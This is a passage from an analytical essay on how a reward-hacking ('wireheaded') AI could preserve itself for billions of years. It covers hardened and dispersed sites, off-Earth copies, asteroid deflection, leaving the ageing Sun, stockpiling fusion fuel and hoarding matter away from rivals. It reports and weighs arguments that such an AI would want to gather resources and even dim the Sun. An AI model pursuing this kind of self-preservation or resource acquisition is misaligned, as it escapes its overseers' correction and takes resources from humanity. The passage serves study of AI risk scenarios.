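The sulphur from a super-eruption would also dim the Sun around the world for several years. According to Inquirer's *Volcanic ‘super-eruptions’ more frequent than thought*, an eruption in 1963 lowered average global temperatures by 0.2–0.3°C for about a year, and the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago was 10,000 times bigger. The cooling does not grow in proportion to the eruption's size, because sulphur particles in dense clouds clump together and fall out sooner. In the same article,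 Rougier says the debris from Toba may be roughly comparable to that from the dinosaur-killing impact, with a "huge amount of uncertainty". People with stone tools lived through Toba, so a prepared machine in a shelter probably could too.

With transport and power grids down, the AI's sites could not send each other parts, so each would need its own supplies. The thousand spares that could keep the AI running for centuries would easily outlast a few years of darkness. But the AI might lose the supply chain on the surface and have to rebuild it before the spares ran out.

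### One site, several continents or another world

The AI could harden a single site, put sites on several continents, or keep a copy off Earth. Every site in the table is assumed to be deep underground, far from volcanoes and coasts, with its own power and spare parts.

| Event | One hardened site | Sites on several continents | Copy off Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 50–140 m | Survives unless it is a direct hit | Survive | Survives |
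| Asteroid of 1 km | Survives unless it lands within tens of kilometres | Survive | Survives |
| Super-eruption | Survives | Survive | Survives |
| Asteroid or comet of 10 km | Probably survives, but may be unable to rebuild | Probably survive, with a better chance of keeping some factories | Survives, but needs its own industry to last |
| Object of 100 km | Probably lost | Probably lost | Survives |

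Hardening provides most of the protection against impacts and eruptions, and the AI already has good reason to keep several sites on Earth in case of fires and floods. Putting those sites on different continents helps mainly because, if ash shuts the factories on one continent, factories elsewhere can make the parts to restart them. For the same reason, the AI would want to bury one complete set of essential machines, even if most of its factories stayed on the surface.

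An object 100 kilometres wide would have about 1,000 times the energy of a ten-kilometre one at the same speed. It would heat Earth's whole surface so severely that no industry could survive. If the interval between impacts kept growing with size at the same pace, such an object would hit Earth about once every 100 billion years. That gives a chance of about 0.1% in 100 million years, though extending the trend this far is little more than guesswork.

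A copy buried on the Moon, with its own industry, would survive all of these events.

### Deflecting an asteroid

Sites on several continents would limit the damage from an impact, but deflecting the asteroid or comet would prevent the impact. On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) deliberately hit Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, much more than predicted, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026).

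*The Dynamical State of the Didymos System Before and After the DART Impact* (2025) gives the change in Dimorphos's speed as 2.7 millimetres per second. That could be enough with an early start. A push along an asteroid's path around the Sun also changes the length of its orbit, so the asteroid drifts away from its old position by about three times the speed change multiplied by the time. To shift it by Earth's radius takes

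6,400,000 m / (3 × 0.0027 m/s) ≈ 790 million seconds,

or 25 years.

Part of the push on Dimorphos came from debris that flew backwards off the asteroid, like exhaust from a rocket. Engineers describe this with a number called beta, the asteroid's change in momentum divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. An early estimate of beta was 3.61, assuming Dimorphos had a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from spacecraft and Hubble images and got 2.13, which means the debris roughly doubled the push. Combined with the measured deflection, their result implies a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre. At that density, the early estimate becomes 3.61 × 1,435 / 2,400 = 2.16, close to theirs.

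In one representative simulation by Song and colleagues, debris faster than a metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but provided 71% of the extra push. Particles under three centimetres in radius accounted for 96% of the area that scattered light but only 59% of the extra push. So a bright cloud of debris doesn't prove that a deflection worked well.

ESA's Hera spacecraft has since reached the two asteroids, and ESA released its first findings in November 2026. DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid, while the boulder fields elsewhere look unchanged. Dimorphos is also tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) had predicted that sideways pushes from ejected boulders would tilt Dimorphos's orbit by about 0.85 degrees, a tilt that Hera should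 be able to measure. Hera can also test the density that Song and colleagues inferred.

These results make deflection look workable, but its effects look hard to predict, at least for loose piles of rubble. A wireheaded AI would have time to practise on harmless asteroids and could send a second spacecraft if the first push went wrong. It would need to aim carefully, because a mistake could turn a near miss into a hit.

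Larger asteroids are harder to deflect. At the same density, a ten-kilometre asteroid has about 290,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so with 25 years of warning the AI would need about that many collisions like DART's, or much larger spacecraft or nuclear explosives. But an asteroid this large would be easy to see long in advance, and each doubling of the warning time halves the push needed to deflect it.

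### 2024 YR4 and the search for asteroids

In December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, two days after its closest approach to Earth. On 27 January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The chance rose above 3% before further observations ruled out an impact on Earth, though a 4.3% chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon, according to Parolari's *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* (2026).

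NASA (2026) used James Webb Space Telescope observations from 18 and 26 February 2026 to calculate that the asteroid will miss the Moon's surface by 21,200 kilometres. Astronomers had measured its path more precisely; the path itself had not changed. The estimated chance of an impact often rises at first, because better measurements narrow the range of possible paths while Earth is still within it, and then falls to zero once the range no longer includes Earth.

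Astronomers identified a possible impact almost eight years ahead and then ruled it out, so to that extent the warning system worked. But they found the asteroid only after it had passed Earth, because it had approached from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't see. If it had been on course to hit in December 2024, there would have been no warning.

Telescopes in space can cover more of this region and follow faint objects for longer. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) describes a test with an imaginary ten-metre asteroid on the same path as 2024 YR4. Webb, unlike telescopes on the ground, could rule out an Earth impact before the asteroid became too faint to see.

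NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find asteroids wider than 140 metres. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts its cost at $1.6 billion and its launch in 2028, and estimates that it will take 10 to 12 years to find 90% of these asteroids, the target set by Congress. Deflection is further behind, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no deflection system ready to use.

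### Why comets leave little warning

Long-period comets come from the far edge of the solar system and take centuries to millions of years to orbit the Sun. Most of those that could hit Earth are not in any catalogue because nobody has observed them passing through the inner solar system. They are also very faint until the Sun warms their ice. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, less than two years before it passed about 140,000 kilometres from Mars in October 2014.

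These comets are also faster than asteroids. A typical one would reach Earth at about 50 kilometres per second, compared with 20 for an asteroid, so it would carry about six times as much energy per kilogram.

With one year of warning, a small push would not have time to add up over several orbits. The AI would have to move the comet sideways by 6,400 kilometres in about 32 million seconds, which takes a speed change of 20 centimetres per second, about 75 times what DART achieved. For a kilometre-wide comet with the same density as Dimorphos, that would take about 22,000 collisions like DART's. This makes Cohen's comet harder to deflect than an asteroid. Larger telescopes further out could find comets years earlier, and the AI could keep heavy interceptors waiting in space, since a spacecraft built after the discovery would probably arrive too late.

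### A watch before a settlement

A system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would be worth building quite early. There is a 38% chance that an asteroid wider than 140 metres will hit Earth in the next 10,000 years, and the impact could destroy an industrial region that would take decades to rebuild. One NEO Surveyor space telescope costs about 1% of what chipmakers spent on equipment in 2025, so an AI that maintained a chip industry could easily afford several. If its system stopped 99% of kilometre-wide asteroids, one would hit on average every 60 million years instead of every 600,000. Factories on Earth could build all the telescopes and interceptors, and losing a few would do no immediate harm.

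Deflection would not prevent eruptions, but sites on several continents would survive them. The AI can also choose sites on old, stable parts of the continents, away from the kinds of places where super-eruptions happen.

The remaining threats are large comets and the very rare objects too big to deflect. If long-period comets cause a tenth of ten-kilometre impacts, which is only an assumption, an AI that stopped every asteroid but no comets would face one such impact every 2.5 billion years on average. The chance of one is 0.04% in a million years and 4% in 100 million, and a buried site would probably survive it. An AI that is never satisfied with its level of safety might still want a copy on another world to guard against this risk. Impacts and eruptions would give it little reason to hurry, though, and it could spend a million years preparing the copy.

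## The ageing Sun and the limits of energy

A wireheaded AI might go a billion years without a ten-kilometre object hitting Earth, but the Sun is slowly growing brighter and will almost certainly make Earth too hot for any shelter. Astronomers know roughly when this will happen. An AI that lasts that long will have to leave Earth, and how long its reward continues may then depend on its supply of energy.

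### From a brighter Sun to a white dwarf

The Sun fuses hydrogen into helium in its core. As helium builds up, the core contracts and gets hotter, which speeds up fusion. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, calculate that the Sun brightens by 1% every 110 million years and will be about 10% brighter in a billion years.

Animals will probably be at risk first. *The future lifespan of Earth's oxygenated Atmosphere* (2021) estimates that oxygen will fall below 1% of its present level in about 1.08 billion years. Land plants might last longer. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that complex life on land could plausibly have about 1.86 billion years left, and very likely has more than a billion. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes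 that the last plants would die at close to the temperature at which Earth may start losing its oceans.

Earth could lose its oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. In a runaway greenhouse, warm seas evaporate, the vapour traps more heat, and the seas evaporate faster. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) estimates that a moist greenhouse will start in about 2.1 billion years if rock weathering responds only weakly to heat, and possibly much later if it responds strongly. A runaway greenhouse would start in 2.19 billion years according to one climate model, but in only 1.1 billion according to another. The loss may also be slow. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) suggests that once oxygen and ozone decline, the upper atmosphere will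 be colder and let less water through.

When the hydrogen in its core runs out, about five billion years from now, the Sun will start to swell into a red giant. In Schröder and Smith's model, it reaches its peak in 7.59 billion years, when it will be 2,730 times as bright as today and wider than Earth's present orbit. By then it will have lost a third of its mass, and its weaker gravity would let Earth drift out to 1.5 times its present distance. But Earth raises a tidal bulge on the Sun, which pulls the planet inward. Schröder and Smith conclude that this pull is strong enough for the Sun to swallow Earth.

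Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, reach the opposite conclusion using a newer calculation that gives weaker tides. In their main model, the Sun swallows Mercury and Venus, but Earth survives. The result depends on how much mass the Sun loses in its second giant phase. They estimate this from L₂ Puppis, a giant star that started with about the Sun's mass, but two measurements of its mass loss differ by a factor of about 80. The lower one falls just inside the range where Earth's fate is unclear. Tides in some pairs of stars also look stronger than the models predict, so Earth's survival seems likely at best.

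Nearly eight billion years from now, after its giant phases, the Sun will be a white dwarf, a small, dense star with about half its present mass. It will have no fusion to keep it hot, so it will fade for as long as it exists.

### What ends life and what ends a machine

Losing oxygen would not harm a computer and would slow the rusting of its factories. Heat is a much more serious problem. A moist greenhouse could begin at an average surface temperature of about 77°C. Chips can tolerate that temperature, but it makes cooling harder and speeds up wear. After a runaway greenhouse, Earth might resemble Venus, where the surface is about 460°C.

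Digging deeper only delays this heat, though it protects well against radiation and impacts. Heat takes roughly 30,000 years to spread through a kilometre of rock, and the planet's interior is already hot. A refrigerator could keep a site at 77°C on a Venus-like Earth, but it would need at least 1.1 joules of work for every joule of heat it removed, and it could never stop for long without putting the reward at risk.

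| Time from now | Event | Complex life | Buried machine with its own power |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.1 billion years | Oxygen nearly disappears | Mostly ends | Unharmed |
| 1.1 to 2.2 billion years or later | Ocean loss begins | Ends | Must refrigerate or leave |
| 7.6 billion years | Red-giant peak | Long gone | Destroyed, even if Earth survives |
| Nearly 8 billion years | White dwarf | Long gone | Could return, but would get little sunlight |

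The debate about whether the Sun swallows Earth therefore makes no difference to the AI's plans. Even if Earth moved out to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun, a dark surface on it would reach nearly 1,400°C at the red-giant peak, which is above basalt's melting point of about 1,200°C.

### Passing stars

Another star could disrupt the planets before the Sun does. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, simulated the solar system's next five billion years with a realistic sequence of passing stars. About 19 stars come within a parsec (3.3 light-years) of the Sun every million years, and nearly all of them have no noticeable effect on the planets. But in five of 1,000 simulations, the solar system lost at least one planet. In one of these, a star a quarter as massive as the Sun passed the Sun at 55 times Earth's distance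 from it, and every inner planet eventually hit another planet or left the solar system.

Kaib and Raymond estimate that Earth has about a 0.2% chance of colliding with another planet or being ejected from the solar system in five billion years, or one such disaster every 2.5 trillion years on average. Mars has about a 0.3% chance of being lost. A star that disrupts one planet often disrupts several, so copies of the AI on Earth and Mars would share some of this risk.

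If Earth were ejected from the Solar System, its surface would freeze, but a buried site with its own reactor could keep the reward running. A collision with another planet would destroy everything on Earth, but the AI would have plenty of warning. At 38 kilometres per second, the star in the example would have taken about 26,000 years to cover the last parsec, and the planets' orbits usually take far longer than that to become unstable after a star passes.

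### Shading Earth, moving it or leaving it

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) examines how a civilization could stay on Earth indefinitely. The simplest measure is a sunshade near the point between Earth and the Sun where their gravity lets an object keep pace with Earth. Harry's formula implies that a disc about 7,000 kilometres in radius could cover the Sun's present face. Offsetting a 10% brightening would take a tenth of the disc's area, about 15 million square kilometres, which is slightly smaller than Russia. The shade would need constant steering. During the red-giant phase it would have to block the Sun completely, and Harry concedes that a failure would then wipe out life on Earth within hours.

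Moving Earth 5% farther from the Sun would also offset a 10% brightening. Astronomers have suggested steering a large asteroid past Earth every few thousand years, so that each flyby transfers a little orbital energy from Jupiter to Earth. The whole move would take about 1.2 × 10³² joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 23 million years.

The most ambitious option is to remove gas from the Sun, because a lighter star burns its fuel more slowly. Harry simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, about a twentieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. This kept Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. The process would remove about 13% of the Sun and use about 1% of its power, collected by mirrors made from 0.7% of Mercury.

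All three projects protect the climate of a whole planet, which a wireheaded AI doesn't need. It could move a few sites and a small industry to the outer solar system with much less effort. According to *Life after death* (2025), Jupiter will spend about 370 million years in the habitable zone of the red-giant Sun, but a machine would do better further out. Even at Neptune, whose orbit will have widened too, a dark surface would briefly reach about 27°C when the Sun is brightest. A site inside one of Neptune's moons would easily survive this. It would get very little sunlight before and afterwards, but it would have plenty of ice from which to extract hydrogen.

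The outer solar system is not permanent either. *The Solar System* (2024) predicts that passing stars will eventually strip the white dwarf of its remaining planets. Kaib and Raymond cite a study in which the giant planets are lost this way within 30 to 40 billion years after the Sun becomes a white dwarf. This might have little effect on a buried machine, as long as it had fuel.

An AI that wanted starlight could move to a red dwarf, a small star that burns its hydrogen very slowly. In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) estimated that the longest-lived stars last about 10¹⁴ years. The nearest red dwarf is 4.2 light-years away, a trip of about 32,000 years at 40 kilometres per second. A million spares in cold storage might last only 14,000 years, so the ship would have to travel faster or make its own parts.

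An AI could also wait for a star to come closer. Kaib and Raymond's rates of stellar flybys imply that over a billion years, one of the smallest stars, a red dwarf, should pass at about 60 times Neptune's distance from the Sun, some 150 times closer than the nearest star is now. The ship would still have to match the star's speed, but the journey could take centuries instead of tens of thousands of years. Red dwarfs can flare violently, so the AI would want to bury its computers there too.

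None of these moves requires the AI to grow. It could build the new sites, check them for a few million years, and abandon the old ones. If it had to leave in a billion years and the move took a hundred million, it could wait 900 million years before starting.

### How long a stock of hydrogen would last

Away from the Sun, the AI would need its own fuel. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules. Suppose the AI stores 10¹⁵ kilograms of hydrogen, which it could get from an icy comet about 26 kilometres wide, and its site uses one megawatt, enough for 1,000 GPUs:

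10¹⁵ kg × 6.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 6 × 10²⁹ J

6 × 10²⁹ J / 10⁶ W ≈ 6 × 10²³ s ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ years.

That is more than a million times the present age of the universe, but it assumes a reactor that can fuse ordinary hydrogen, which nobody knows how to build. That reaction is very slow even in the Sun. Deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, is much easier to fuse, but it makes up only about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. With the same proportion in the comet, the deuterium alone would last about three trillion years. The calculation also leaves out the heat a reactor would waste and the power needed by the factories that replace the AI's parts. If the whole system used a gigawatt, the original stock of hydrogen would last 20 trillion years.

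Storage might be the weakest point. A tank that leaked one part in a billion every million years would lose most of its hydrogen in about 10¹⁵ years, a twentieth of the time the fuel was supposed to last.

Larger energy stocks exist. Harry estimates that the solar system's giant planets hold 3.8 × 10²⁶ kilograms of fusion fuel. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the mass of the stars in a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies, at 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the Sun and these stars are 70% hydrogen and that the reactors are perfect.

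| Stock | Energy in joules | Years at 1 megawatt | Years at 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ kg of hydrogen | 6 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Giant planets | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| The Sun | 9 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Stars of a supercluster | 10⁶⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 4 × 10⁴³ |

### Why it might still gather more

An agent that wants the longest possible reward and has no time horizon would prefer 4 × 10¹⁶ years of reward to 2 × 10¹⁶. Twice as much hydrogen could provide twice as much reward.

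The AI might even want to act quickly. The Sun fuses 10¹⁵ kilograms of hydrogen about every 27 minutes, enough to run the one-megawatt site for more than 10¹⁶ years. SC2_Alexandros (2025), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost any AI that valued its own longevity would therefore try to dim the Sun and save its hydrogen. An agent that counts every future year equally, without end, does have this incentive, but the post's claim of near-certainty is much too strong. LessWrong's moderators judged that the post did not quite meet their standard for new users.

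An AI with a finite horizon needs far less energy. If Ring and Orseau's horizon, m, is a billion years, a one-megawatt site needs only about 50,000 tonnes of hydrogen to cover it. The horizon moves forward as time passes, so the AI would have to keep topping up its stock, but it would not need a star.

More fuel also helps only if the AI survives to use it. If something destroys the whole system at a constant rate h, and the fuel lasts T years, the expected duration of the reward is

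(1 / h) × (1 − exp(−hT)).

Suppose the AI is so well protected that total loss happens once in a trillion years on average. With fuel for 2 × 10¹⁶ years, it can expect about a trillion years of reward, and doubling the fuel adds almost nothing. At this level of risk or higher, improving safety is far more valuable than collecting another comet for fuel. An agent with no penalty for effort might do both anyway, and it might also want to keep distant fuel away from rivals.

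### Making the energy last longer

The AI could also try to get more reward out of each joule. In his 1979 paper, Dyson asked whether life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a living thing could be rebuilt to work at any temperature, and that it would think more slowly in proportion as it got colder. Its energy use would fall with the square of the temperature, so a colder being would get more thoughts out of each joule.

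It can't simply keep cooling, however, because its ability to radiate waste heat falls even faster, with the cube of the temperature. Dyson's solution is hibernation. The being thinks for a while, then sleeps while its radiator gets rid of the heat. In his example, both its temperature and the share of time it spends awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Its total experienced time then grows as

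∫ t^(−3/4) dt = 4 t^(1/4),

which has no upper limit. Its total energy use is proportional to ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which stays finite however long it continues. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Hibernation, like switching off stored hardware, would suit a wireheaded AI only if it counts reward by the steps its program runs. An AI that counts reward by calendar years would do better to stay awake on as little power as possible.

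Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that Dyson's plan fails. By then, astronomers had found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In such a universe, the temperature of space never falls below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, so the energy savings from cooling eventually stop. Krauss and Starkman also argue that no civilization can collect an infinite amount of energy in any expanding universe. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break, and if nobody is there to repair it, the sleeper never wakes up.

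Krauss and Starkman make an exception for an existence that consists only of "eternal reshuffling of the same data". A finite memory has to erase old information to make room for new, and erasing produces heat, whereas shuffling the same data could in principle go on without producing any. A reward that always reads 1 seems close to that exception. But an AI that monitors its surroundings and repairs its parts keeps taking in new information, and one that stopped doing so would not last. Even with their limit, Krauss and Starkman think there is enough energy for beings with metabolisms like ours to exist for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

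Sandberg and colleagues propose a different way to save energy: collect resources early and wait to use them. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. The cosmic background radiation, now at about three degrees above absolute zero, will fall to its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. They call the wait aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and suggest that it might explain why nobody has seen aliens.

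The full gain would require memory bits lighter than electrons. Sandberg and colleagues give a more realistic limit of about 10⁻⁸ degrees. The universe will reach that temperature in 270 billion years, and it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 300 million. The AI would also need far better computers first. At room temperature, a megawatt could power about 3 × 10²⁶ erasures per second, but 1,000 modern GPUs perform only around 10¹⁸ operations per second. Each operation erases many bits, but most of the energy goes to other losses, which a colder sky would not remove.

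Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilization has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues assume that waste heat must go into the background radiation, but it could go into any matter that is not yet in equilibrium. For example, an engine running between a hot rock and a cold one can power bit erasures and put the waste heat into the cold rock until both reach the same temperature. An ideal engine would get the same number of erasures out of the rocks today as in a trillion years.

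On this argument, waiting helps a civilization only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Until then, Bennett and colleagues conclude, the cooling sky is one more reason to take over as much matter as possible, even inert matter. They doubt that their simple model captures every feature of the real universe, but their thermodynamic objection looks right. It favors expanding over waiting, at least for an agent that wants as many computing steps as possible.

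Sandberg and colleagues also mention "stay at home" civilizations, whose goals have an upper limit that they can eventually reach with local resources. A wireheaded AI with a finite horizon would be one of these, because its total reward cannot exceed m.

### Proton decay and vacuum decay

Even with unlimited fuel, the reward might not last forever, because matter may be unstable. Some theories predict that protons decay into lighter particles. Physicists look for this with Super-Kamiokande, a huge tank of very pure water in Japan. The part they monitor holds about 8 × 10³³ protons, so if protons lasted 10³³ years on average, about eight would decay there every year.

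Physicists have never seen a convincing case of proton decay. *The Final Frontier for Proton Decay* (2024) gives the strongest limit, a lifetime of more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. Two searches from 2026 covered less studied decays. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports one candidate for each decay, about what background particles would produce, and sets limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) sets a limit of 1.72 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and an invisible particle. These limits are minimum lifetimes, and protons may never decay.

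If protons decay, copies offer little protection, because the decay rate would be the same everywhere. Extra matter helps only as a supply of spares. An AI that started with all the matter in the Sun and kept rebuilding itself from what was left would have less than two tonnes after only about 62 average proton lifetimes. Proton decay could also destroy most of a supercluster's hydrogen long before a one-megawatt site could use it. But over the 2 × 10¹⁶ years of the worked example, fewer than one proton in 10¹⁸ would decay.

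Vacuum decay would be far more sudden. Empty space may be in a state that is stable for now but does not have the lowest possible energy. If a small region dropped to a lower-energy state, it would form a bubble that expanded at nearly the speed of light, with different laws of physics inside. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 20 physicists for the probability that such a decay is possible. Their answers averaged 45.6% but varied widely. Seven gave 70–95%, seven gave 10% or less, and six said 50%, often because they thought nobody could know.

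If the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at extremely high energies, a common estimate of the average wait for vacuum decay is around 10¹³⁹ years, with error bars that reach down to about 10⁵⁸ years. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024) stresses that such estimates depend strongly on exact particle properties at energies far beyond any experiment. Undiscovered particles could also change the estimates. In the two models that *Predictive hadronic axion models from asymptotically safe quantum gravity* (2026) examines, the vacuum lasts several orders of magnitude longer than in the Standard Model.

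A bubble that reached the solar system would destroy every copy there within hours, and no warning could travel much faster than the bubble. Some copies would be safe only if the copies were billions of light-years apart, so that the expansion of the universe kept the bubble from ever reaching all of them.

The AI could at least avoid causing the decay itself. Stone and colleagues also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay, if it is possible at all. Eleven of the 20 physicists gave a probability of zero, but five gave 90% or more. Some suggested artificial black holes or particle accelerators as large as the Sun, neither of which a wireheaded AI would need to build.

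## Rival civilizations

Dispersal protects a wireheaded AI much less against a rival civilization than against natural hazards such as asteroids, because a rival could search for every shelter, learn from failed attacks, and strike all the copies at once. Three sites that each face an independent 1% yearly risk have a one-in-a-million chance of all being lost in the same year. If an enemy can destroy any site and finds the others once it has found one, the chance is close to 1%.

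Military strength may affect the risk from rival civilizations, although it would not help against the ageing of the Sun. Missiles might deter an attacker or attract one, so the AI's own conduct could raise or lower the hazard rate. Rivals might also arise among the AI's own copies, but here a rival means a civilization, biological or artificial, that began around another star.

### The chance that nobody else exists

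In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and most estimates of the time needed to settle all of it are around ten million years, yet astronomers have found no sign of anyone. People usually approach the question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

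N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of those planets that develop life and then intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that others could detect, and the number of years they remain detectable.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the lack of any sign of other civilizations seems strange mainly because people use a single best guess for each factor when estimating how common civilizations are. Their toy example multiplies together nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations,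 and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but mostly because of a minority of very crowded galaxies. The median is about nine, and a few low factors are enough to leave a galaxy with none.

The real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues think this rate could plausibly vary by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, because nobody knows how chemistry first produced something that could evolve. Their model centres the rate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and gives it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean result is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. They then update the result with different kinds of evidence.

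| Evidence included | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No permanent settlement has reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

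The last row depends on the assumption that civilizations spread and stay. The whole table depends on the very wide range for the origin of life, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of being alone in the galaxy is 41% before any update. The argument that an empty sky needs no special explanation seems right, but it would be much weaker if biologists found that life starts easily.

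### The grabby aliens model

Even if an AI is alone today, rivals could appear within the billion years it plans for. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate when a rival might arrive. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the region it controls, keeps new civilizations like ours from appearing there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

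The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. If evolution has to pass n "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of passing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, so most advanced life should appear late, on planets of small stars that outlast the Sun. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless n is below three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain humanity's early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that starts in empty space has to start early.

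The model has three parameters.

- **The power, n**, comes from Earth's history. If life on a planet passes all its hard steps in time, the steps and the time left over should be about equally long on average. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and three to 12 as the plausible range.
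- **The birth rate** comes from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby soon, and treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.
- **The expansion speed** comes from the empty sky. If grabby civilizations spread slowly, many of their regions would look wider than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so almost everyone they have not yet reached sees nothing. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the evidence badly.

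With these values, about one grabby civilization arises per million galaxies. Together they already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants also expanded, they would meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to two billion years. An AI could almost ignore this if it planned only a million years ahead, but would need to account for it if it planned a billion years ahead.

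### Objections to the model

Hard steps are the most disputed part. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the idea in 2025. If complex life had to wait for something slow but reliable, such as the build-up of oxygen in the air, its late arrival on Earth would not show that it was unlikely to evolve. The power n could then be small, and humanity might not be early.

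One data point is also weak support for treating humanity's date as typical. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that a universe mostly full of civilizations, with an empty patch around us, is hard to reconcile with the principle that no large region of space is special. It grants that surveys of distant galaxies could test the idea.

The speed estimate assumes that expansion causes visible changes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that machines might expand without any effect that present surveys would detect. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, the empty sky is no longer evidence about speed.

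Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models only the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading machines, the machines' speed, and the earliest date they could appear, and leaves out hard steps. If the machines travel at a tenth of light speed and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

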